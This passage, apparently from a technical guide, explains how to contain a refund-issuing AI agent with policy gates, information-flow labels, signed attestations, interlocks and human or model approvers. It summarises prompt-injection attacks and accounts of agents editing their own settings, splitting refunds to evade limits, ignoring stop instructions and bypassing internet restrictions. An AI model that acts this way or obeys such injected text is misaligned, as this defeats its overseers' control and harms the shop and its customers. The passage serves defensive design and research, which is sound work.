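If every retry gets a new identifier, the gate cannot detect a repeat, and Ann may be paid twice. If the shop uses "refund, order 4471" as the identifier, the gate will block a second, legitimate part-refund on that order in the same run. The second mistake is safer because staff will hear about it.

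A payment that times out leaves the shop unsure whether the money moved. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising tool calls, counts an attempt against the agent's quota even if the tool then fails. If an attempt also uses up its approval, the agent can't pay twice, but someone has to check whether Ann received her money and issue a new approval if she did not.

### What the agent must not be able to change

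The policy, the program that enforces it and the log must all be outside the agent's reach. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In the most permissive mode, all three agents could edit their own settings files, although the researchers did not test whether the changes took effect. Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own session records. When the researchers added a forged entry to a session record and resumed the session, all three agents loaded the entry as a message from the user. A log that can be altered this way is poor evidence, and an attacker can use it to instruct the agent. In Anthropic's hosted service, the log is append-only and stored outside both the sandbox and the agent's main program.

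A guard that fails should deny the proposed action. Claude Code and Codex CLI can each use a language model to judge proposed actions. Li and colleagues replaced the model's replies with five kinds of failure, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection. Both agents blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. However, Codex CLI stored the verdict in a file that the agent could write to.

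In the shop, the payment service should treat no response from Cedar as a refusal. A Cedar outage then stops every automatic refund, so staff need a way to issue urgent ones themselves.

### The separation-of-duties study

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests most of these choices together. The design divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". An executor rechecks the approval and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent cannot write to the gate, the policy or the log.

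The tests contain 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attempts to alter or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Jing ran them on eight variants of the system. "Ask" counts as permission, on the cautious assumption that an agent might approve its own request. Five of the variants show the main steps:

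| Variant | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a check that the file has not changed since approval | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox (as deployed) | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The attack figures cover the 117 disguised attacks that could run. A variant that accepted only typed requests permitted 22.2 per cent of the 18 attacks that applied to it, so that figure is not comparable with the others.

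The last two rows differ only in the sandbox, so the fall from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent is due to the sandbox, not the division of roles, as Jing states. The file check made no difference to disguised attacks, but with it the system blocked 90.3 per cent of altered or reused approvals, up from 61.3 per cent.

The 7.7 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those (7.6 per cent) had an effect. The two rates are close, but the model had also predicted five successes among the 94, and none of them was among the five that occurred. In one of those five, the agent deleted a file outside its permitted area, because the sandbox restricted deleting less tightly than writing. The evidence that the sandbox helps is stronger. When Jing switched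 it off, 45 of 88 comparable attacks changed from blocked to executed, and none changed the other way.

The false denials affected six of the 54 ordinary tasks. Jing traces them to the gate allowing a temporary folder that the sandbox did not. A builder could remove some of them by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of folders.

The deployed system also had a "false allow" rate of 23.0 per cent, which would match 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. Some of these may be cases the gate would have sent to a person, since "ask" counts as permission. In the fault tests, the system failed closed 87.5 per cent of the time, so a broken guard did not always deny the operation.

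The tests exposed four defects in Jing's own system:

- A coding error made two kinds of typed request fail every time, which looked like strictness.
- The log lost records when several programs wrote to it at once, up to 31 per cent of them with eight writers.
- An approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an attacker could swap the file afterwards.
- An attacker could use the same approval again.

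Design review had found none of them. A test that deleted a decoy file revealed the third, and a test that replayed a used approval revealed the fourth.

Jing also asked three language models to enforce the rule themselves by requiring approval before any dangerous action. They permitted 94.7 per cent of the disguised attacks. That figure overstates their failures because it counts a request for confirmation as permission, and it comes from a smaller sample of cases. The study used one Windows computer, and the same person built the system and wrote the tests.

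### Checking that the boundary is closed

To check that mediation is complete, a builder needs a list of all the paths to an effect. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) counts every process that runs for the agent as part of the agent, so the list has to include the paths open to those processes. Son first claimed that a kernel-level gateway covered all 123 paths from agent to system. A rebuilt test listed 59 paths, six of which reached system resources without a check, so Son withdrew the claim.

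AI laboratories have also wrongly assumed that their own boundaries were closed, as OpenAI did before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

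To test its boundary, the shop can list every way to give a customer something of value, including the maintenance script and direct changes to the database. A developer then tries each one from inside a worker's environment without going through the check, and confirms that the attempt fails. The shop should repeat the test whenever it adds a tool, changes the network or issues a new credential.

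## Verifying the facts that a decision relies on

Even if every refund request passes through Cedar, Cedar can only apply the shop's rules to the facts it receives. Those facts can be wrong for three reasons:

- **The agent supplies them.** A worker gives an order's age as 12 days, and the application passes that number to Cedar.
- **They come from untrusted text.** A worker copies a bank account number from an email into a refund request.
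- **They change after the check.** An order qualifies at 14:03, but by the time the shop pays, Ann has already got her money back through her card company.

The decision point can avoid the first problem simply by taking every fact from a source that the agent cannot write to. The order database meets this condition only if no worker can correct the dates in it.

### Labels that follow the data

Untrusted text is harder to deal with because the agent has to read emails to do its job. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and limits its use. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* divides this into three steps. Software labels each piece of data when it arrives, passes the labels on to anything computed from that data, and checks them before each tool call. The check works whether or not the model notices an attack.

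Integrity labels record whether an attacker could have influenced the data. In the simplest case, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Combining a trusted value with an untrusted one gives an untrusted result, written T ⊔ U = U.

Confidentiality labels record who may read a piece of data, and data combined from several sources may be read only by people allowed to read every source. In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with early sales figures and another from Marco, who is not allowed to see those figures. A reply based on both emails has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without approval.

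Software can't determine which part of a language model's input produced which part of its answer, so the safe rule is to give the answer the combined label of everything the model has read. Under that rule, a single untrusted email makes all of a worker's later requests untrusted, and a policy that requires trusted input for payments would block every refund. Two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

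### An email with a new bank account

Suppose Ann logs in and asks for the refund on order 4471 that she emailed the shop about. An attacker has also emailed the shop in her name, claiming that her card is cancelled and giving a new account number. An ordinary worker reads the attacker's email and requests a $180 refund to that account. The request satisfies the shop's refund rules, so Cedar allows it.

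CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, would stop this payment. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, both describe how it works. In the shop, the steps would be:

1. A privileged model reads Ann's request and the tool descriptions, but not the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the emails, extracts the payment details and issues the refund.
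2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the emails and labels them as untrusted.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns the account number. The interpreter stores the number in a variable and gives it the emails' label.
4. Before the interpreter calls the refund tool, it checks the label of each argument. The shop's policy forbids payments to an account that came from an untrusted source, so the interpreter refuses the call.

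Using two models protects the sequence of actions. If the attacker also asked for a list of customers in the forged email, nothing would happen, because the program has no step that sends one. But the attacker can still choose the account number that a legitimate step uses, so CaMeL also needs the labels.

| Value | Origin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Order 4471 | Ann's request after she logged in | Trusted |
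| $180 | The order database | Trusted |
| New account number | The quarantined model, from the email | Untrusted |
| Ann's original card | The order database | Trusted |

A refund to the original card would pass. If Ann really has a new account, she can enter it herself after logging in.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time. When a tool returns a value that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the value and shows the model only a variable name. The model can still pass that variable to the refund tool. FIDES labels the call and its arguments separately. Here the call is trusted, because the model chose it without seeing the email, but the account number is not. The policy can require both to be trusted. For an ordinary message, it might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body.

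When the next step depends on what an email contains, the FIDES planner can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner see it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The original design hid the screen from the planner entirely, so the adapted version lets the planner see yes-or-no answers. It also caps the number of calls, because the planner could eventually reconstruct everything by asking repeatedly.

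### What the labels miss

Labels can't establish whether the kettle is broken. Suppose CaMeL's program issues a refund if the email reports damage and otherwise asks for a photo. An attacker can't add a step to this program, but can get the refund by writing in the email that the kettle is broken. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL's guarantee permits it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets "needs_review" to false, then changes it to true if an email mentions fraud. If the email doesn't mention fraud, the second assignment never runs, and the variable keeps its trusted label even though the email determined its value. The paper concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents generate. Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee for their own agent loop, but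 it covers only direct flows of data, not what someone could infer from the agent's choice of actions.

An incorrect label also defeats the check. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label content from private code repositories as trusted and content from public ones as untrusted. This is easy to automate, but a private repository can contain text that someone pasted from outside.

The enforcing software can have faults too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Several of the systems use information-flow control, but none of the 21 came with a proof that its enforcement was correct.

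### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings and a set of planted attacks. With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against any design they tested. However, the researchers had labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show that a shop would know which fields to label.

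The checks also prevented the agents from completing many harmless tasks. The table gives the share completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper also reports a much smaller loss of 6.3 per cent, but that figure comes from a stronger model, o1, with the checks off. In banking, the setting closest to the refund agent, FIDES completed little more than half of the tasks. Many of the tasks it did not complete required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

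CaMeL has a similar drawback. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data, so it could not add steps in response to what the data showed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gave an earlier, more favourable account, describing CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance.

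Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. Both CaMeL and their extension of it blocked 17 tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks.

Stronger models also resist AgentDojo's attacks better without any labels. In a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several agents, attacks on unprotected systems succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent with Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. With so few successful attacks, it is hard to measure how much protection CaMeL adds for the newest models. The researchers warn against treating those models as immune, because attackers who adjusted their methods in a large public competition had some success against every frontier model tested.

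### What the 2026 systems improve

The shop's orchestrator can undo CaMeL's protection when it passes work to a worker. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database, and the orchestrator included it in its message to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole message as the user's request, so it also emailed the data to an outside address.

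The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keep their labels when they reach the next agent. On the adapted AgentDojo tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the change lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL works for agents arranged in a hierarchy, as in the shop, but not yet for agents that exchange messages as equals or share a memory.

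*CaMeLoT* moves part of the check to before the program runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path, to look for violations. One of its rules is:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that may come from an untrusted source. The rule would reject the program for Ann's refund before the interpreter fetched any email. The privileged model would then receive the path that broke the rule and could write a new program, perhaps one that pays the original card.

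The model checker can also require later steps. For example, it can require a program that opens an incident ticket to then resolve or escalate it. This check establishes only that the program contains the step, so the step may still fail. *CaMeLoT* could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo before the program runs. The other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a shared file.

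Another improvement reduces the number of approvals people must give. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) extends FIDES with a planner that takes the labels and policies into account. With the model o4-mini, the extended system completed 73.2 per cent of tasks and scored 19.2 for human approvals, compared with 75.7 per cent and 36.8 for FIDES.

Developers can already try some of this. Microsoft offers FIDES as a component of its Agent Framework, and GitHub's command-line coding agent has experimental support for labels.

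### Signed statements about the world

Labels record where a fact came from, but some decisions need a fact that is in neither the conversation nor the shop's records. Salfeld-Nebgen's attestation model, from June 2026, has an independent source check each such fact and sign the result. In the software-deployment example, the process works like this:

1. The agent declares that it intends to put a feature into production. The hub, which controls deployment, issues a random identifier for this intent and lists the three statements it needs.
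2. The agent goes to the testing service, the code-review service and the security scanner. Each one checks its own facts and signs them together with its name, the intent's identifier and an expiry time. The testing service's statement, for example, records that the tests passed and covered 94.2 per cent of the code.
3. The hub verifies each signature with a key registered in advance. It confirms that every statement has the right identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing.
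4. The hub passes the signed facts to its Cedar policy. If Cedar allows the deployment, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a permission limited to that action.

The agent carries the evidence but can't forge it because it doesn't have the signing keys. It also can't reuse last week's test result, which has a different identifier. The hub then issues a signed receipt, which the policy for a later action can require as evidence.

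The testing service's statement in the example does not identify which version of the software it tested. If the intent does not specify the version either, the service could test one version and the hub could deploy another. A builder should include a fingerprint of the software in every statement and have the hub compare that fingerprint with the software it is about to deploy.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature proves who made a statement but not whether it is true. If an attacker takes over the testing service or steals its key, the hub will accept false results. The model also cannot stop an agent from dividing a harmful goal into permitted steps. For example, one deployment might add a hidden, disabled function and a later one might enable it, and each could pass its tests, review and scan. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests that people review unusual patterns of actions, and notes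 that collecting several statements may be too burdensome for routine operations. Looking up the order is enough for most of the shop's refunds.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a similar system that requires each piece of evidence to be of a specified type, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved change record. If evidence is missing, the system sends the request to a person. It wrongly allowed none of 60,000 test cases, but the cases were synthetic. In a separate test on 150 cases based on European and Austrian regulations, a language model's decisions were closer to those of human reviewers than the system's were, because the system's fixed rules were more cautious.

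### How long a statement should last

An expiry time on a signed statement limits how old a fact can be when a system acts on it, but a shorter expiry means more statements expire before the system can use them. Suppose a shop needs a signed statement from the card company for every refund above $500, confirming that the customer has not already reclaimed the money. The shop gets the statement when the refund request arrives, then waits for staff approval. If the statement has expired by the time staff approve the refund, the shop gets a new one and pays immediately.

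Let T be the time until expiry and m the average wait for approval. If approval is equally likely to arrive in any minute, the share of refunds that need a second statement is

e^(−T/m)

Let λ be the small chance per minute that a customer reclaims the money. The share of refunds that the shop pays on an outdated statement is then approximately

λ[m − (T + m)e^(−T/m)]

The expression in square brackets is the average age of the statements at payment, counting a new one as zero. With an average wait of one hour and a 1 per cent chance per day that the fact changes, 100,000 refunds would give these results:

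| Expiry | Refunds that need a second statement | Refunds paid on an outdated statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 11 |
| 4 hours | 1,800 | 38 |
| None | 0 | 42 |

A four-hour expiry prevents few mistakes because staff approve most refunds before then. With a five-minute expiry, the shop needs a second statement for nearly every refund, so it might as well always check again just before paying. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends this final check for facts that can change abruptly.

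The expiry also has to allow time to collect all the evidence. If an agent requests a test result that is valid for five minutes and then starts a ten-minute security scan, the test result will expire before the scan finishes.

The card company's records could still change in the few seconds between a final check and the payment. For facts in its own database, the shop can eliminate this gap by making the check and the payment one indivisible step, as it does with the authority version.

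## Adding interlocks to actions that cannot be undone

A final check matters most for payments because the shop can't undo them. It can ask Ann to return $620, but it can't take the money back. The shop needs an interlock for such actions. Factories and hospitals used interlocks long before AI agents existed, and their experience shows how interlocks fail.

### Permissives, trips and fail states

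A permissive is a condition that must hold before an action can start, while a trip stops an action already under way. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank that can overflow if the control system regulating how fast it fills opens the valve by mistake. The trip is a separate safety system, with its own level sensor, logic and valve, that shuts off the flow when the level gets too high. A rule that the pump can't start while the tank is nearly full would be a permissive.

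The designer also chooses a fail state, the condition the equipment goes into when the interlock breaks or loses power. A valve that fills a tank should close, but one that supplies cooling water should usually stay open because closing it could cause an accident.

In the shop, staff approval for refunds above $500 is a permissive, and an emergency stop on all refunds is a trip. A trip can prevent further payments but can't recover the one that triggered it, so an irreversible action needs a permissive. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls an agent's request for approval after such an action "notification rather than control". When the approval records are unavailable, the payment service should withhold the refund, because the shop can correct a late refund more easily than a wrong one.

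### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a cancer radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

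The Therac-20 turned out to have related software faults, which nobody had recognised because its hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries. An interlock can therefore hide the fault it protects against, so a builder should log and investigate every time one acts.

One weakness in the Therac-25 software was that it tested and set shared values in separate steps, so another task could change a value in between. The shop's eight refund workers have the same problem when they all read a total of $9,600.

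AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, partly because testing had supposedly reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure. Leveson later said in Create Digital, an engineering magazine, that the machine's risk assessment "led to dangerous complacency".

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, modified it and told users that safety had improved. Three months later, a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed another patient. Leveson and Turner explain that the eventual changes included a hardware circuit that halts the beam after one pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. The circuit works whether the cause is a broken part or an undiscovered software error.

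An agent's payment limit is normally software, but it can run in a separate service with its own credentials and data. That separation is easy to lose. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls even the hardware backups that companies still use.

### How often an interlock fails

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers who apply the standard to an interlock that rarely has to act calculate its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it won't work when needed. The largest part of this probability usually comes from dangerous undetected failures, which stay hidden until a test or a real emergency reveals them.

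Let λ be the rate of these failures and τ the time between tests. Just after a test, the interlock works. The chance that it has failed then rises almost steadily to λτ by the next test, so the average is

λτ / 2

If an interlock has one failure per million hours and is tested yearly, its average probability of failing on demand is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. It would fail on about one demand in 230.

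Suppose the plant has two such interlocks, and either can stop the action alone. The probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)². Its average over the year is (λτ)²/3, or about 0.00003, which is 170 times lower than with one interlock.

That calculation assumes that the two fail independently. But they may share a power supply, or a technician may set both sensors wrongly. If a fraction β of failures affects both at once, the average becomes

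((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

With β at 10 per cent, the result is about 0.00046. The second interlock now improves the system by a factor of less than ten, and common failures account for about 95 per cent of what remains. More frequent tests help in every case:

| Arrangement | Yearly test | Monthly test |
|---|---|---|
| One interlock | 0.0044 | 0.00037 |
| Two, with 10% of failures common to both | 0.00046 | 0.00004 |
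| Two, with no common failures | 0.00003 | 0.0000002 |

One interlock tested monthly does slightly better than two that are tested yearly and can fail from a shared cause, provided that each test finds every fault.

Repairs can cancel the benefit of a second interlock. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of interlocks that takes a month to repair. If the operators disconnect both for that month and keep the process running, they add about 0.0015 to the probability of failure, which they can avoid by stopping the process. The shop should likewise hold large refunds while a developer repairs the approval service.

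### Why the arithmetic does not cover agents

These formulas describe parts that fail at random times, in systems that need the interlock less than once a year. An interlock on large refunds may be needed every day. For frequent demands, the standard uses the average frequency of dangerous failures, which Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Calculation of PFH*. Changing the measure doesn't solve the larger problem that design errors are not random.

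A design error is present from the first day, and repeating a test that missed it will not find it. If the shop runs two copies of the same approval program, both have the error, so β is in effect 100 per cent. Two teams could write different programs, but both would implement the same mistake if the requirements were wrong, and Leveson and Turner observe that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements rather than coding errors. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimates β for industrial equipment from operating history, which a new approval service does not have.

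An agent can also respond to a refusal by trying something else. Suppose the payment service holds worker 3's request for a $620 refund for approval, and the worker then requests two refunds of $310. Each is under $500, so two redundant interlocks would both allow them, even when working as designed. The worker needn't intend any harm, just as the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested had only switched tools after an error. The shop can prevent this by applying the $500 limit to the running total that the payment service keeps for each order.

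### Interlocks for the refund agent

The shop can build several interlocks around its payment service. The thresholds here are examples:

| Control | Trigger | Fail state | Sign that it has stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | An order's refunds would exceed $500 | The money stays and the request waits | Staff approve a bad request planted as a test |
| Two-person approval | An order's refunds would exceed $5,000, or someone wants to raise a limit | The request waits for both people | The second approval always follows within seconds |
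| Delay | A refund would go to a new bank account | The payment waits 24 hours, and staff can cancel it | Payments leave early, or nobody reads the notices |
| Spending limit | The day's total would exceed $10,000 | The payment service refuses the refund | The recorded total differs from the bank's |
| Rate limit | A worker requests more than ten refunds in an hour | Further requests wait | A restarted worker gets a fresh count |
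| Credential revocation | Staff suspect that a worker is compromised | The payment service rejects the worker's calls | A revoked test credential still works |
| Emergency stop | Any employee presses it | No refunds leave until a named person resets it | Payments continue during a drill |

Both kinds of approval must apply to one exact request, as in the earlier fingerprint design. A second approver adds little protection if they approve because the first did, or if both read only the agent's summary. The shop can hide the first decision from the second person and show both people the order record.

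A delay and a rate limit give people time to notice a problem. Neither checks whether a refund is right, so they are useless if nobody is watching. At ten refunds an hour of up to $500 each, one faulty worker could still pay out $5,000 in an hour, half the daily limit.

The emergency stop must work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Both instructions were text that the model could fail to follow. The shop's emergency stop should instead make the payment service refuse new refunds and discard queued ones.

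To make the stop fail safely, the payment service can require a fresh "run" signal every few seconds. If the stop system loses power, the signal ends and payments stop. Staff will also need a list of half-finished tasks, such as a refund that went out before the worker recorded it in the ledger. Where halting would cause harm, the shop needs a runtime assurance monitor to hand control to a backup.

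### How people answer permission requests

An approval gate can hold every payment for review and still fail because staff approve them without checking. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

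Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support an automatic alternative. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, so developers may be more careful on real projects. If the shop's staff did no better, they would approve about 86 per cent of dangerous requests, roughly 200 times the failure rate of the single interlock with a yearly test.

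People did better in Yan's study of 113 participants from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the out-of-scope ones. The requests were in plain language and more than a third were out of scope, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long series of technical ones. Staff who approve refunds all day are probably in a position closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

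Self-reports also suggest that attention declines. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

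*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in the behaviour of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality directly.

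Even active reviewers can miss defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied widely. A log showing that Dana opened the order page before approving a refund is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

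*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises the EU AI Act as requiring that human overseers be able to intervene and override the system, and that they stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An approval button alone does not meet these requirements.

The shop can test whether staff are still checking requests, just as it would test an interlock. Like Anthropic, it can plant an occasional bad request that the payment service will never pay. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals.

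### Fewer and better-timed requests

One response to reviewer fatigue is to send the reviewer fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. In the model, sending more actions to the reviewer makes the system safer up to a point and then less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before the harmful one. Turan presents both results as reasons to run a study with people, not as findings about them.

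The shop then has to choose which requests to send to staff. When reviewers in Turan's study labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some platforms sort actions into tiers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. For refunds, Cedar can settle every case that the written rules decide, leaving staff only the cases that need judgement.

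A builder may not be able to choose whether an agent asks for approval before each action. When Michael and Roesner examined commercial agents in mid-2026, ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to grant approval in advance.

The timing of requests may matter too. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end, but this preference doesn't show that people catch more mistakes that way. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents and 3 per cent of individual permission requests, so they engage more with plans. But some of those rejections may only mean the user wanted a different approach, and a person who approves a plan to refund Ann can't catch a wrong account number that the worker enters later.

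Users can also set permissions by category. In Yan's study, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. This group received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than the group that had to approve each action.

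The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. They then approved 67 per cent of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw every action. It isn't clear why they were more permissive, and Yan assigned some later participants to this group without randomisation. For the shop, it is safer to use categories to settle cases in advance, for example with "never" for a refund to an account the customer hasn't registered.

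Software could also learn from a person's earlier answers to approval requests, as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) proposes for access to personal data. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A system trained on such approvals could therefore learn to allow actions that the person accepted only because they were tired.

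### Approval by a second agent

A model is an attractive replacement for a human reviewer because it doesn't tire. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses one model to review another's actions, and it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Auto mode was the default starting mode on every plan by version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If it isn't available, the session starts with manual approval, which is a sensible fallback. The agent also returns to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

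A reviewer can outperform a tired person and still share the agent's blind spots. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, measure this with the correlation ρ between two reviewers' mistakes. If each reviewer misses a share p of bad requests, it follows that both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10 per cent of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent (correlation ρ = 0), 1 per cent of bad requests get past both. This rises to 5.5 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and 10 per cent at ρ = 1, where the second reviewer adds nothing. ρ acts like β in the hardware calculation. When reviewers use the same family of models and there is no better evidence, He and Yu treat ρ as high, possibly 1.

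Different models can still fail together if they read the same misleading text. Hidden instructions in a courier's report may take over both the worker and the agent that checks it. The worker might also write a persuasive justification for the refund.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a partial remedy. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. An early version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its authority. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The shop can avoid that mistake by requiring a recorded approval for the exact refund, so that no model has to infer consent from a conversation.

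A study by He and Yu tested a panel of reviewers with different models and roles, some of which could veto a change. The panel approved 0.3 per cent of unsafe changes to computer infrastructure, compared with 18.5 per cent for a single reviewer, and typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds. He and Yu built the system they tested, and the results come from invented scenarios that exclude ambiguous cases. A panel with vetoes is also likely to refuse more safe requests, so a builder should compare how often each system does so.

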